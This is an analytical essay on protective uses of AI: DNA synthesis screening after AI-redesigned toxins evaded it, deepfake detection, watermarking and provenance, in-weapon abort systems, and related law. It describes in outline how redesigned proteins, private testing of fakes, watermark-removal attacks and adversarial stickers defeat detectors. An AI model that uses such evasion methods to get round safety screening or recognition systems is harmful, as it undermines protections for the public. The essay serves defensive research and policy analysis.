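Comparing sequences with a database catches a dangerous one only if it resembles something in the database. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could produce dangerous sequences that don't. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can rewrite much of the chain while trying to preserve the shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

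Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann first tried this on a computer with a single toxin, and the redesigned versions passed the screening software of two large suppliers. They then organised a larger test with suppliers, software developers and biosecurity specialists, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The team generated 76,080 sequences from 72 proteins of concern, using three openly available design models. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), these proteins were mostly toxins, with a few from viruses. Another AI tool predicted how each redesigned protein would fold, which gave the team a rough idea of which might still work. Four developers of screening software then ran the sequences through their products.

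The software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones. eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one product flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins. After the developers updated their software, it still missed about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences.

Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unknown whether they work. A redesigned toxin that escapes detection but is no longer toxic is no use to an attacker. The software missed 3% of the suspicious designs, but it could miss a much higher or lower share of working weapons. Most of the test also concerned single toxins, and an attack involves many more steps after obtaining the DNA.

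The team treated the weakness like a software flaw. Before publishing, they told trusted people in industry and government and helped repair the screening software. The repair was easier than for most software flaws because only a few companies develop the screening products, and they don't have to wait for millions of computer owners to install an update.

The researchers also had to decide what to publish. Other scientists needed the data to check the work, but a list of redesigned toxins could help an attacker. The journal published the paper, and the sensitive data went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva. AIChE describes a tiered system in which scientists must apply to IBBIS for the more dangerous material. This is staged access applied to data, and it probably hinders science little, since few people need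 the sequences to understand the result.

### Did the repair last?

In July 2026 much of the same team published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They cut 5,505 of the dangerous sequences into short pieces and ran about 700,000 pieces through the repaired products. Two of the four products did about as well on most of the pieces as they had on whole sequences, without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

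The result is encouraging, but the test had two limits. Wittmann and colleagues included only sequences that at least three of the four products had already caught at full length, so the test can't show how the products would handle the ones they had missed. It also used far more dangerous sequences (5,505) than harmless ones (1,036), whereas a supplier might see hardly any dangerous orders in a million. About 1,000 harmless examples are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the kind of rate that determines how much work screening creates.

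Laboratory experiments that used harmless proteins as stand-ins provide some evidence on whether redesigned proteins work. Wittmann and colleagues cite them as evidence that current AI tools may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that the repaired software misses it. They expect this to change as design tools improve, at which point software that relies on resemblance will stop being useful.

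The proposed successor would judge a sequence by its predicted function instead of its similarity to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because, although the number of possible proteins is vast, physics and chemistry restrict which ones can work, and a model can learn those restrictions. It suggests starting with toxins, which cause harm in simpler ways than whole viruses do. But no such product is ready for suppliers to use. Wittmann and colleagues don't know whether the function of very short pieces can be predicted, and think that screeners would probably also need information about the customer and related orders. Customer checks will therefore become more important as sequence screening gets weaker.

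### Screening rules in 2026

The United States used to ask suppliers to screen orders, and now requires screening for some customers. Under a policy issued on 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

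The policy replacing the 2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is stronger in three ways. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will test the screening software and the suppliers by trying to deceive them, whereas suppliers previously largely vouched for themselves. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

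The policy doesn't cover private buyers, though. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and somebody with bad intentions would look for such a supplier. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many benchtop machines already in use also fall outside the rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a news report from *Science*, says that she and two other experts welcome the policy with reservations. One of them, Drew Endy of Stanford University, doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

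Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mandatory screening suits AI companies because another industry would do the checks, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their companies would bear the cost.

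One country's rules can't cover synthetic nucleic acids that people order from abroad. The European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill, according to the campaign group ARI (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway if they have to meet them to sell in the United States.

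The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. This condition matters because 80% coverage would stop most attackers if they chose suppliers at random, but an attacker who could identify the other 20% would order from one of them.

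### Three ways to check a recording

Anyone can supply faked media by downloading a voice or video generator, running it at home and sending the result to anybody. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary election. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like his colleagues.

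A detector for faked media looks for traces of the generator, such as unnatural patterns in the pixels or in the rhythm of a voice. Developers usually train it on examples of real and generated material, so it learns the traces that particular generators leave, and newer generators leave different ones. Compression, cropping and background noise can erase the traces.

Two evaluations published in 2025 measured the effect. For the first, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered online in 2024. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best freely available detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than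 they had on older benchmarks, so detectors that had looked nearly perfect were doing little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Some of the material came from users of a website for checking suspicious content, so the collection may have contained more difficult cases than an ordinary news feed.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea compared 16 detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector trained on celebrities' faces was much worse at recognising fakes of other people. That is a serious weakness in a tool against fraud, where the person being faked may be a victim's colleague or relative rather than a celebrity.

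Retraining detectors on newer fakes helps. Chandra and colleagues improved the free detectors by training them on part of their collection. But detectors need retraining whenever a popular generator changes, and until then, their published accuracy applies only to older fakes.

A watermark avoids much of this because the generator adds a pattern to the image. Suppose it uses a secret key to choose 1,000 places in an image and make each one slightly lighter or darker. An ordinary photograph will match the key in about 500 places by luck. The chance that it will match in 700 or more is far less than one in a billion billion. So a good watermark causes almost no false alarms, even among billions of images. Real systems such as Google's SynthID are more complicated, but they also look for a signal that is very unlikely to occur by accident.

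The absence of a watermark proves almost nothing about whether media is authentic. A forger can use a generator that doesn't add one, or an open-weight generator with the watermarking removed. Watermarks can also be fragile. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several kinds of image watermark and cut the detection rate of even the most resistant one to 43%. Watermarking is therefore good for labelling what honest people make with commercial tools, but much weaker against fraudsters.

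Signed records of origin are meant to identify genuine material instead. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations jointly developed a standard for these records, called C2PA. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a note to a file, recording where the file came from and what was done to it. The device or program then uses a secret key to sign the note together with a hash of the file. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has been changed without being signed again. A forger would have to steal a newspaper's key to put its signature on fake footage.

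A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but not that the scene is real. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake. Most genuine recordings have no signature, and a witness filming police violence may have good reasons not to attach one. Websites also often discard the signed record. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and users had to open the description to see this.

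Lawmakers have mostly regulated labelling. The EU AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output in a way that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. These rules make ordinary synthetic material easier to recognise, but a labelling offence won't deter somebody who is already committing fraud.

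### Where a detector can stop something

Suppliers hold the DNA until they have finished checking the order, and they can refuse to send it. Because an order takes days to make, a second check may delay it only slightly. A faked recording, however, can do its damage within minutes of reaching its audience, and identifying it as fake the next day won't recover a payment or reopen a polling station.

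Failing a screen is also much riskier for a DNA buyer than for a forger. A buyer whose order arouses suspicion has given a name and address, and the supplier may report the order to the authorities. A forger who has a copy of a detector can test fakes on it privately and release only those that pass. If the detector misses 10% of fakes at random, a forger who makes 20 versions has an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, but would also keep it from the journalists and voters who need it.

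False alarms do more damage in politics than in DNA screening. A scientist can explain what a flagged order is for, but a politician caught on a genuine recording can use a detector's mistake to claim that the recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that liars get from such doubts the *liar's dividend*. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos would flag 10,000 in a million, and each error could serve as an excuse. Because the detector itself causes this harm, newsrooms have good reason to treat its score as grounds for further checking and not publish it as a verdict.

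Some companies can act as checkpoints for faked media. A bank can delay an unusual payment, a telephone company can block a campaign of automated calls, and a large platform can limit how far a suspicious advertisement spreads. Even a mediocre detector may reduce risk there, because it only has to flag cases for a second look. A company can also protect itself without detecting anything, by requiring staff to call a known number before they make a large transfer. The call takes a few minutes and works just as well against newer generators, so a company that buys a deepfake detector instead is unlikely to be minimising its risk.

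Without a checkpoint, a better detector mostly helps forgers find what to fix. It may still be useful for a few months, and journalists and courts will need it to check particular recordings. But its developer has to keep paying to retrain it just to maintain its accuracy, and the public may trust whatever it fails to flag.

DNA screening could end up in the same position if AI tools become able to design working proteins unlike any in a database, or if people can easily make DNA on machines that bypass outside screening. For now it has a much better chance of working, since governments can still regulate the suppliers and the machines. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural or accidental epidemics.

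## Using AI to stop weapons from striking protected people and places

A crew that has fired a missile often can't stop it, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target a minute later. Galliott and Scholz proposed putting a minimally-just AI (MinAI) inside the weapon as a last check. It would examine the target area as the weapon approached, and it would only be able to call off the strike.

### The argument

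Galliott and Scholz cite strikes that went wrong, such as a missile that hit a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. They point out that many weapons already carry an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides them to the target. AI could use the seeker's images to recognise a red cross, and the weapon's memory could hold the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. A complete ban on AI in weapons would forbid these functions along with the dangerous ones. Galliott and Scholz conclude that states have a moral duty to develop MinAI, and should start testing it so that it can become part of the standards for reviewing weapons.

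*The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020), a later handbook chapter, describes AI more as something that makes armed forces more capable than as a weapon. It also sets out a 14-part code for MinAI. The code calls for a "positive balance of risks", which sounds much like the net-harm test. It also calls for machines that minimise innocent casualties, but leaves any decision to sacrifice specific lives to military commanders.

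Few people would dispute that weapons hit protected sites. The rest of the argument depends on how well MinAI would work, how the people using it would behave, and whether anybody is trying to ban it.

### How MinAI works

People choose the target as usual and send it to the weapon. Onboard software then searches the seeker's images for a short list of protected things: emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, listed locations, signs of surrender, and people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for example because they are wounded or captured). If the software detects one that the planners didn't expect, the weapon abandons the order and follows a fail-safe instruction. The system keeps a log so that investigators can review the decision.

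The fail-safe might send a missile into an empty field or detonate it high in the air. Debris would land somewhere in either case, so people should choose the place before launch. If the weapon chose its own crash site, it would be deciding where to do harm, and MinAI is supposed to leave such decisions to people.

MinAI stops a strike only if the protective symbol it detects is unexpected. Suppose the planners know that the enemy has painted a red cross on a rocket store, and the Red Cross has confirmed that it isn't a medical site. They can record the cross as expected, and the strike goes ahead. Without this rule, anyone could stop the weapon by painting a red cross on its target. But the rule also makes MinAI depend on the people whose mistakes it should correct. If the planners wrongly record a real hospital as a fake, MinAI won't stop the strike.

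Galliott and Scholz contrast this with *maximally-just* AI, or MaxAI, which judges whether force is permissible. Their example is the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. When a robot's planning software proposes a lethal action, the governor uses formal logic to check it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. This includes proportionality, so the governor must compare the expected harm to civilians with the military value of the target. MinAI only has to detect anything protected that nobody mentioned.

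A MaxAI system could also identify attacks it classed as morally obligatory, including some that its engineers hadn't foreseen. Its errors could therefore start an attack, while MinAI can only err by failing to stop an attack or by stopping one that should have gone ahead. Galliott and Scholz consider MinAI a duty, but MaxAI optional at best and possibly unethical.

In 2018 they also doubted that computers powerful enough for more general AI would fit into a cheap, expendable weapon. Hardware is much less of an obstacle to MinAI now. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army research paper, reports that efficient recognition models can run on the kind of small, inexpensive hardware that manufacturers increasingly put in drones. Better AI will make MaxAI more capable too, but MinAI would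 still have to make far fewer judgments.

### One strike, four outcomes

Suppose an air force fires a missile at a warehouse that held rockets last week.

- **Correct abort.** A medical charity has moved in since then and put a large red cross on the roof. MinAI detects it and diverts the missile into an empty field. Staff read the log and take the warehouse off the target list.
- **Missed protected object.** The charity is there, but smoke hides the roof. The missile hits the building, as it would have done without MinAI.
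- **False abort.** The rockets are still there, and the software mistakes a red and white tarpaulin for an emblem. The enemy may fire the rockets the next day, or the air force may attack again with MinAI switched off.
- **Deception.** The enemy has painted a red cross on the roof overnight. The missile turns away, and the enemy can repeat the trick on other roofs until the air force notices.

How often each outcome occurs matters more than whether it can occur. Suppose the air force makes 1,000 strikes, ten of them unknowingly aimed at something protected. MinAI detects 80% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. The last column shows the case where an enemy also paints false crosses on 50 lawful targets and MinAI accepts 80% of the crosses as real.

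| Outcome | No deception | False crosses on 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abort | 8 | 8 |
| Protected object missed | 2 | 2 |
| False abort | 10 | 9 |
| Abort caused by deception | 0 | 40 |
| Strike on a lawful target goes ahead | 980 | 941 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off an air force would face. MinAI cuts the number of strikes on protected objects from ten to two. It also aborts about ten lawful strikes when there is no deception and 49 when there is. With deception, about six in seven aborts are mistakes, which would give commanders a strong reason to turn MinAI off.

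The harm from a mistaken abort also varies. If the target is a warehouse, the air force loses a missile and a few hours, but it can check the log and fire again. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, more people could die in those hours than MinAI saves.

### Painted crosses and altered images

Galliott and Scholz describe hiding behind a false red cross as *perfidy*, a betrayal of an enemy's trust in protection under the law of war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. Using a false red cross only to protect a rocket store from a missile may not meet that definition, but Article 38 still forbids it as improper use of the emblem.

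Some fighters will break the law, so Galliott and Scholz also offer practical answers. A red cross has to be conspicuous, so surveillance aircraft can detect a new one. Staff can then ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine and, if it isn't, record the emblem as expected. This should work fairly well for buildings, which don't move, but much less well for a lorry that displays a cross for an hour. In any case, as Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues, the enemy's crimes don't release an attacker from the duty to protect civilians.

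An enemy might also blind the seeker. Galliott and Scholz reply that a humanitarian site wouldn't defend itself this way, so the weapon doesn't need MinAI there. That seems hasty, because a jammer that protects a rocket store will also stop a missile from recognising the clinic next door. A safer rule would be to abort whenever the recogniser is blinded, but then an enemy could prevent strikes by using a jammer. The planners would have to choose between these rules before each strike, based on how sure they were of the surroundings.

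Altered images are a subtler problem. In 2017, researchers put stickers that looked like ordinary wear and tear on a stop sign, and a neural network misread it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every test. Someone could use the same method to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to paint one that a weapon detects but people don't.

Galliott and Scholz cite another team, which repeated the test with a different kind of program and found no errors. The first team had used a *classifier*, which names the object in a picture that someone has already cropped. The second used a *detector*, which has to find the object in the whole scene, as a weapon would have to. But in 2018 the first team showed that altered signs could fool detectors too. In 2026, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues still listed such attacks among the weaknesses of military image recognition, along with a sharp loss of performance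 when real scenes differ from the training data.

Galliott and Scholz want the code and images for MinAI to be public so that researchers can keep attacking and improving them and poorer countries can use them. But an enemy could also use the published code to test in private whether a painted pattern fools the recogniser. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the training images and test results but keep each weapon's finished recogniser secret. Outsiders could still find general weaknesses, although poorer countries would have to train their own recognisers.

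### Would MinAI have prevented recent strikes?

Just Security discusses several strikes that killed civilians or aid workers, and MinAI would probably have stopped fewer of them than one might hope. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US military had mistaken the water jugs he was loading into his car for explosives. There was no emblem to recognise and nobody was surrendering, so MinAI, as Galliott and Scholz describe it, would not have aborted the strike.

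In April 2024, Israeli forces attacked a convoy from the charity World Central Kitchen. The vehicles displayed the charity's logo, but it isn't one of the emblems in the Geneva Conventions. To recognise such a convoy, MinAI would need training on the logos of many aid organisations. It would also need a sensor that could detect them, and the Israeli army said its drone crew couldn't see the logo at night.

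The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a more promising case. Völkerrechtsblog reports that it killed at least 165 schoolgirls. It also cites a *New York Times* report that internal American investigations suggest staff mistook the school for a military base because of outdated data. A missile carrying a recent list of schools might have turned away. But a list drawn from the same outdated data would have contained the same mistake, just as an AI monitor can miss what the model it checks has missed.

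Staff could also have compared the target with an independent, up-to-date map before launch. This check requires no seeker or image recognition, and it leaves more time to resolve any discrepancy. For places that don't move, it would probably prevent most of the same mistakes at a lower cost, so an armed force that buys MinAI instead isn't minimising risk. MinAI is more useful for detecting changes after launch, such as an ambulance arriving or a soldier surrendering.

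Protected people and places are the hardest things to recognise. The ICRC (2026) warns that people's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike, and notes that whether a building has become a military objective may depend on subtle cues that don't fit a general profile. It is writing about weapons that choose their own targets, but software that looks for surrender has a similar problem. A man lying still may be wounded or taking aim, and after heavy shelling a hospital's emblem may be under rubble. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of their argument, Scholz and Galliott accept that some of these recognition tasks are difficult but deny that any is impossible.

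Galliott and Scholz suggest electronic beacons for signaling surrender. A beacon would work through smoke, but soldiers would need one, and an officer who wanted them to keep fighting could refuse to issue it. The handbook chapter treats the denial of surrender technology to combatants as a possible consequence of MinAI. If weapons relied on beacons, a soldier without one could be worse off than before, so MinAI should still detect raised hands and white flags.

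Armed forces have put far more effort into recognising targets than into recognising the people and places they must not strike. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. But Just Security thinks that protective emblems are largely missing from the data used to train military AI, or that the software treats them as background. Aid workers can also resemble soldiers because they travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and keep supplies in guarded compounds.

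Even a well-trained recogniser will make mistakes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that some error is unavoidable in machine-learning systems, which draw statistical inferences. So if the recogniser doesn't abort a strike, a commander can't treat that as evidence that the target is lawful.

### Carelessness and "mass precision"

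The number of strikes on protected people and places is roughly

number of strikes × share aimed at something protected by mistake × share of those that MinAI misses

In the invented example, this is 1,000 × 1% × 20%, or 2. MinAI lowers the last factor but could raise the first two.

The middle factor will rise if planners check targets less carefully because they expect the missile to correct their mistakes. If they made five times as many mistakes, ten strikes in 1,000 would again hit something protected, and MinAI would have no net benefit. If MinAI missed half of all cases instead of a fifth, twice as many mistakes would be enough to cancel its benefit. Galliott and Scholz warn that people who rely on MaxAI may lose their moral judgement, and this could happen with MinAI too.

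The handbook chapter lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility as potential consequences of MinAI, and its code calls for a record of such transfers. A log can show what the software detected, but it doesn't prevent people from assuming that someone else has checked the target. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that human oversight of AI-enabled targeting often meets the formal requirements but fails in practice. It attributes this to poor incentives, opaque systems and *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer too much. The commander should therefore remain responsible for the choice of target even when MinAI fails to abort, because otherwise MinAI could do more to excuse mistakes than to prevent them.

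The first factor, the number of strikes, may matter even more. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) uses the phrase "mass precision" for targeting that becomes faster and larger in scale because it promises accuracy. If the air force in the example responded to MinAI by carrying out five times as many strikes, with the same care over each one, it would again hit ten protected sites. Even perfect aim doesn't make a strike lawful, because the missile could accurately hit a school that was misidentified as a military target.

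The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) says that the use of AI in recent conflicts has been associated with more casualties. That doesn't establish that AI caused them, because an armed force that wants to bomb more may also buy more AI. But it is a good reason to judge MinAI by total harm over a campaign instead of errors per strike.

### What the tests show

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on how AI labels affect decisions to shoot. Their 81 volunteers were cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 short films while acting as a gunner protecting colleagues. In each film, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Some films carried a correct label, some an incorrect one and some none. The researchers copied the style of Athena AI, a commercial system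 that labels objects for soldiers.

The labels made no statistically significant difference for the 54 cadets who watched clear films, so the researchers showed 27 others darker, blurred ones. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The camera, which had an unusual shape, caused most of the mistakes. The researchers' model estimates that when a person in military clothing was labelled incorrectly, cadets watching the clear films had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person had a rifle, but only a 32% chance if the person had the camera. In the blurred films, the chances were 87% and 20%. So the cadets usually shot the person with the camera, and a correct label would hardly have helped, according to the model. The researchers also write that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with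 these figures.

This experiment gives little support to the fear that soldiers will obey AI blindly, or to the hope that labels will stop them from making mistakes. However, the researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people who use a reliable system every day might trust it more. The result does suggest that MinAI has one advantage over labels, because an automatic abort can save a photographer without relying on the gunner to pay attention or change his mind.

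Athena AI has also had a more realistic trial. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, the company said that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group had assessed its software in an exercise with the troops who direct air strikes. Civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise, the kind of situation MinAI would have to handle. But this is the seller's account, and an independent one would be much more useful. Another version is on a prototype armed ground vehicle. Wong's *Cyborg Dynamics Warfighter UGV development breaks cover* describes it as a decision-support tool meant to reduce the operator's mental strain.

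In both cases the AI advises a person, while MinAI would stop the weapon directly. No one seems to have published a trial of a weapon that aborts a strike when it detects an unexpected protected object. Until someone does, nobody can fill in the earlier table with real figures, and the claim that MinAI reduces risk remains a plausible prediction.

### What the law requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The official commentary extends this requirement to existing weapons if a modification changes how they function, so Galliott and Scholz accept that adding MinAI would require a new review.

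Reviewers have usually examined a weapon's technical performance and assumed that people make the decisions. With MinAI, they would also have to test the system's decisions to abort, by measuring how often it misses a red cross in dust or darkness and how often it aborts wrongly, and by checking what is beneath the weapon when the fail-safe operates.

Article 36 doesn't require a state to add MinAI, because an ordinary missile can pass the weapons review without it. Galliott and Scholz want to change this by making protective recognition a recommended standard. They cite the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states planned to reach further agreements as science improved their weapons.

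The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review of autonomous weapons. Just Security points out that no specific American rule requires targeting software to recognise aid workers. It proposes a pass-or-fail test that software fails if it recommends a strike where a protective emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that the software has been tested for the humanitarian organisations and civilian conditions in their region. Because these checks come before launch, people would have time to investigate.

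Several duties in Article 57 bear on MinAI. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, as ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) notes. They must also minimise incidental harm to civilians, including through their choice of weapons and methods. Finally, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection. MinAI would help with this last duty after launch, when the crew may no longer be able to see the target.

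Whether a state that has MinAI must use it depends mostly on the word "feasible", which states commonly take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If a commander has two missiles that are alike except that one has MinAI, and good tests show that MinAI works in the conditions of the planned strike, it would be very hard to justify using the other missile near a hospital. If the commander has only ten missiles with MinAI and 100 without it, saving the ten for crowded areas could be the best way to minimise harm. If fog covers the target and nobody has tested MinAI in fog, the duty to use it is much weaker.

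Lawyers don't usually read Article 57 as requiring states to buy the best available technology. Just Security goes further, arguing that the United States falls short of its duty to take feasible precautions because it does not require emblem recognition. That argument is persuasive for tests before launch, which should be cheap compared with the harm they could prevent, but less so for MinAI itself as long as nobody has published evidence that it works.

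A duty that applied only to states with MinAI would also give other states a reason not to acquire it. A common standard would reduce this problem, and shared training data would help poorer states meet that standard. Just Security suggests the ICRC set up a working group to develop such data and standards.

### Banning autonomous weapons while allowing MinAI

Galliott and Scholz were responding to a 2017 letter in which Australian researchers urged their government to oppose "weaponizing AI". They took this to mean a complete ban on AI in weapons, but the main proposals in 2026 are much narrower. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention. MinAI does not select or engage targets, so it falls outside this definition.

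The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, takes a similar position. The ICRC itself is particularly worried about weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, partly because they endanger soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. MinAI is meant to protect those soldiers, so someone can consistently support both MinAI and the proposed ban.

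A harder objection is that MinAI could make autonomous weapons easier to build and to defend politically. An armed force that has put cameras, processors and software for recognising red crosses into its missiles has done much of the work needed for missiles that choose targets, because the same kind of software can learn to recognise tanks.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must deploy sophisticated autonomous weapons because these reduce the danger to their own troops and spare them moral and psychological harm. By this argument, the weapons would only have to follow the laws of war as well as human-operated systems do on average. A government could cite MinAI as proof that its weapons met that standard.

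*Programmed to Obey* (2025) rejects autonomous weapons even if they follow the law better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but doesn't oblige them to, and the article argues that this human capacity to do more than the law requires is central to the regulation of war. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI makes a related point with the philosopher Michael Walzer's stories of "naked soldiers", in which a soldier could lawfully shoot an enemy he finds bathing but decides not to. MaxAI could remove that choice, while MinAI preserves it as long as people still decide whether to attack.

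Galliott and Scholz compare opposition to MinAI with the campaign against landmines. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and instead adopted mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. They think campaigners undervalue technical solutions like this one. But most states decided that precautions weren't enough and banned the mines, so the comparison also supports MinAI's opponents. This is a good reason to insist that MinAI should never count as a substitute for human control.

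The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up in 2023, takes a broader approach. Its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) says that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into military AI from the start and maintain it throughout the system's life. The report also proposes red lines on the use of AI in nuclear decisions. The commissioners included Toby Walsh, whose university website had carried the 2017 letter. Their approach leaves room for protective functions but would also cover the training data, the target lists and the people using them. That seems right, since several of the recent mistakes happened before any check on board a missile could have caught them.

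States have made less progress on a treaty. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains that any of the convention's 128 member states can block an agreement because decisions require consensus.

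The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to start negotiating a binding agreement immediately.

The experts could use the time to make clear that new rules don't forbid a function that can only cancel a strike a person has ordered against a target a person has chosen. To prevent governments from using MinAI as a loophole, they could also say that the rules for autonomous weapons should apply in full to any weapon that could still choose and attack targets by itself with MinAI switched off.

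## Laws that require, permit or limit protective uses of AI

The law of war doesn't require armies to put recognition systems in their missiles, and EU law doesn't require hospitals to defend their networks with AI. Civil law can still push organisations towards protective tools, because a regulator can fine a company whose security is too weak and a court can make it pay for leaving out a sensible precaution. It also determines who may test other people's systems for flaws and how far a protective tool may intrude on privacy.

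### Duties to reach a level of security

The EU's main law on network security is the 2022 NIS2 directive. It covers 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*). Article 21 requires organisations in these sectors to have security "appropriate to the risks posed", taking into account the state of the art and the cost (EUR-Lex, 2022). Its list of minimum measures includes backups, staff training and vulnerability handling, but not AI.

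*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* mentions AI in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but impose no duties. Under recital 51, governments should encourage any innovative technology, including AI, that could improve the detection and prevention of attacks. Recital 89, on EUR-Lex, recommends that organisations adopt such technology "where appropriate". Governments must promote technical standards without favouring a particular type of technology. However, Article 24 lets them require certified products, so a government could make one kind of tool compulsory if a European certification scheme covered it.

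A company can therefore comply with NIS2 without AI, though this may get harder as the state of the art advances. If most power companies used AI to detect intruders within minutes, a regulator could reasonably conclude that a company whose older software takes a week is not complying. The duty would still be to protect the network, so a company that did this by disconnecting its control systems from the internet could also comply.

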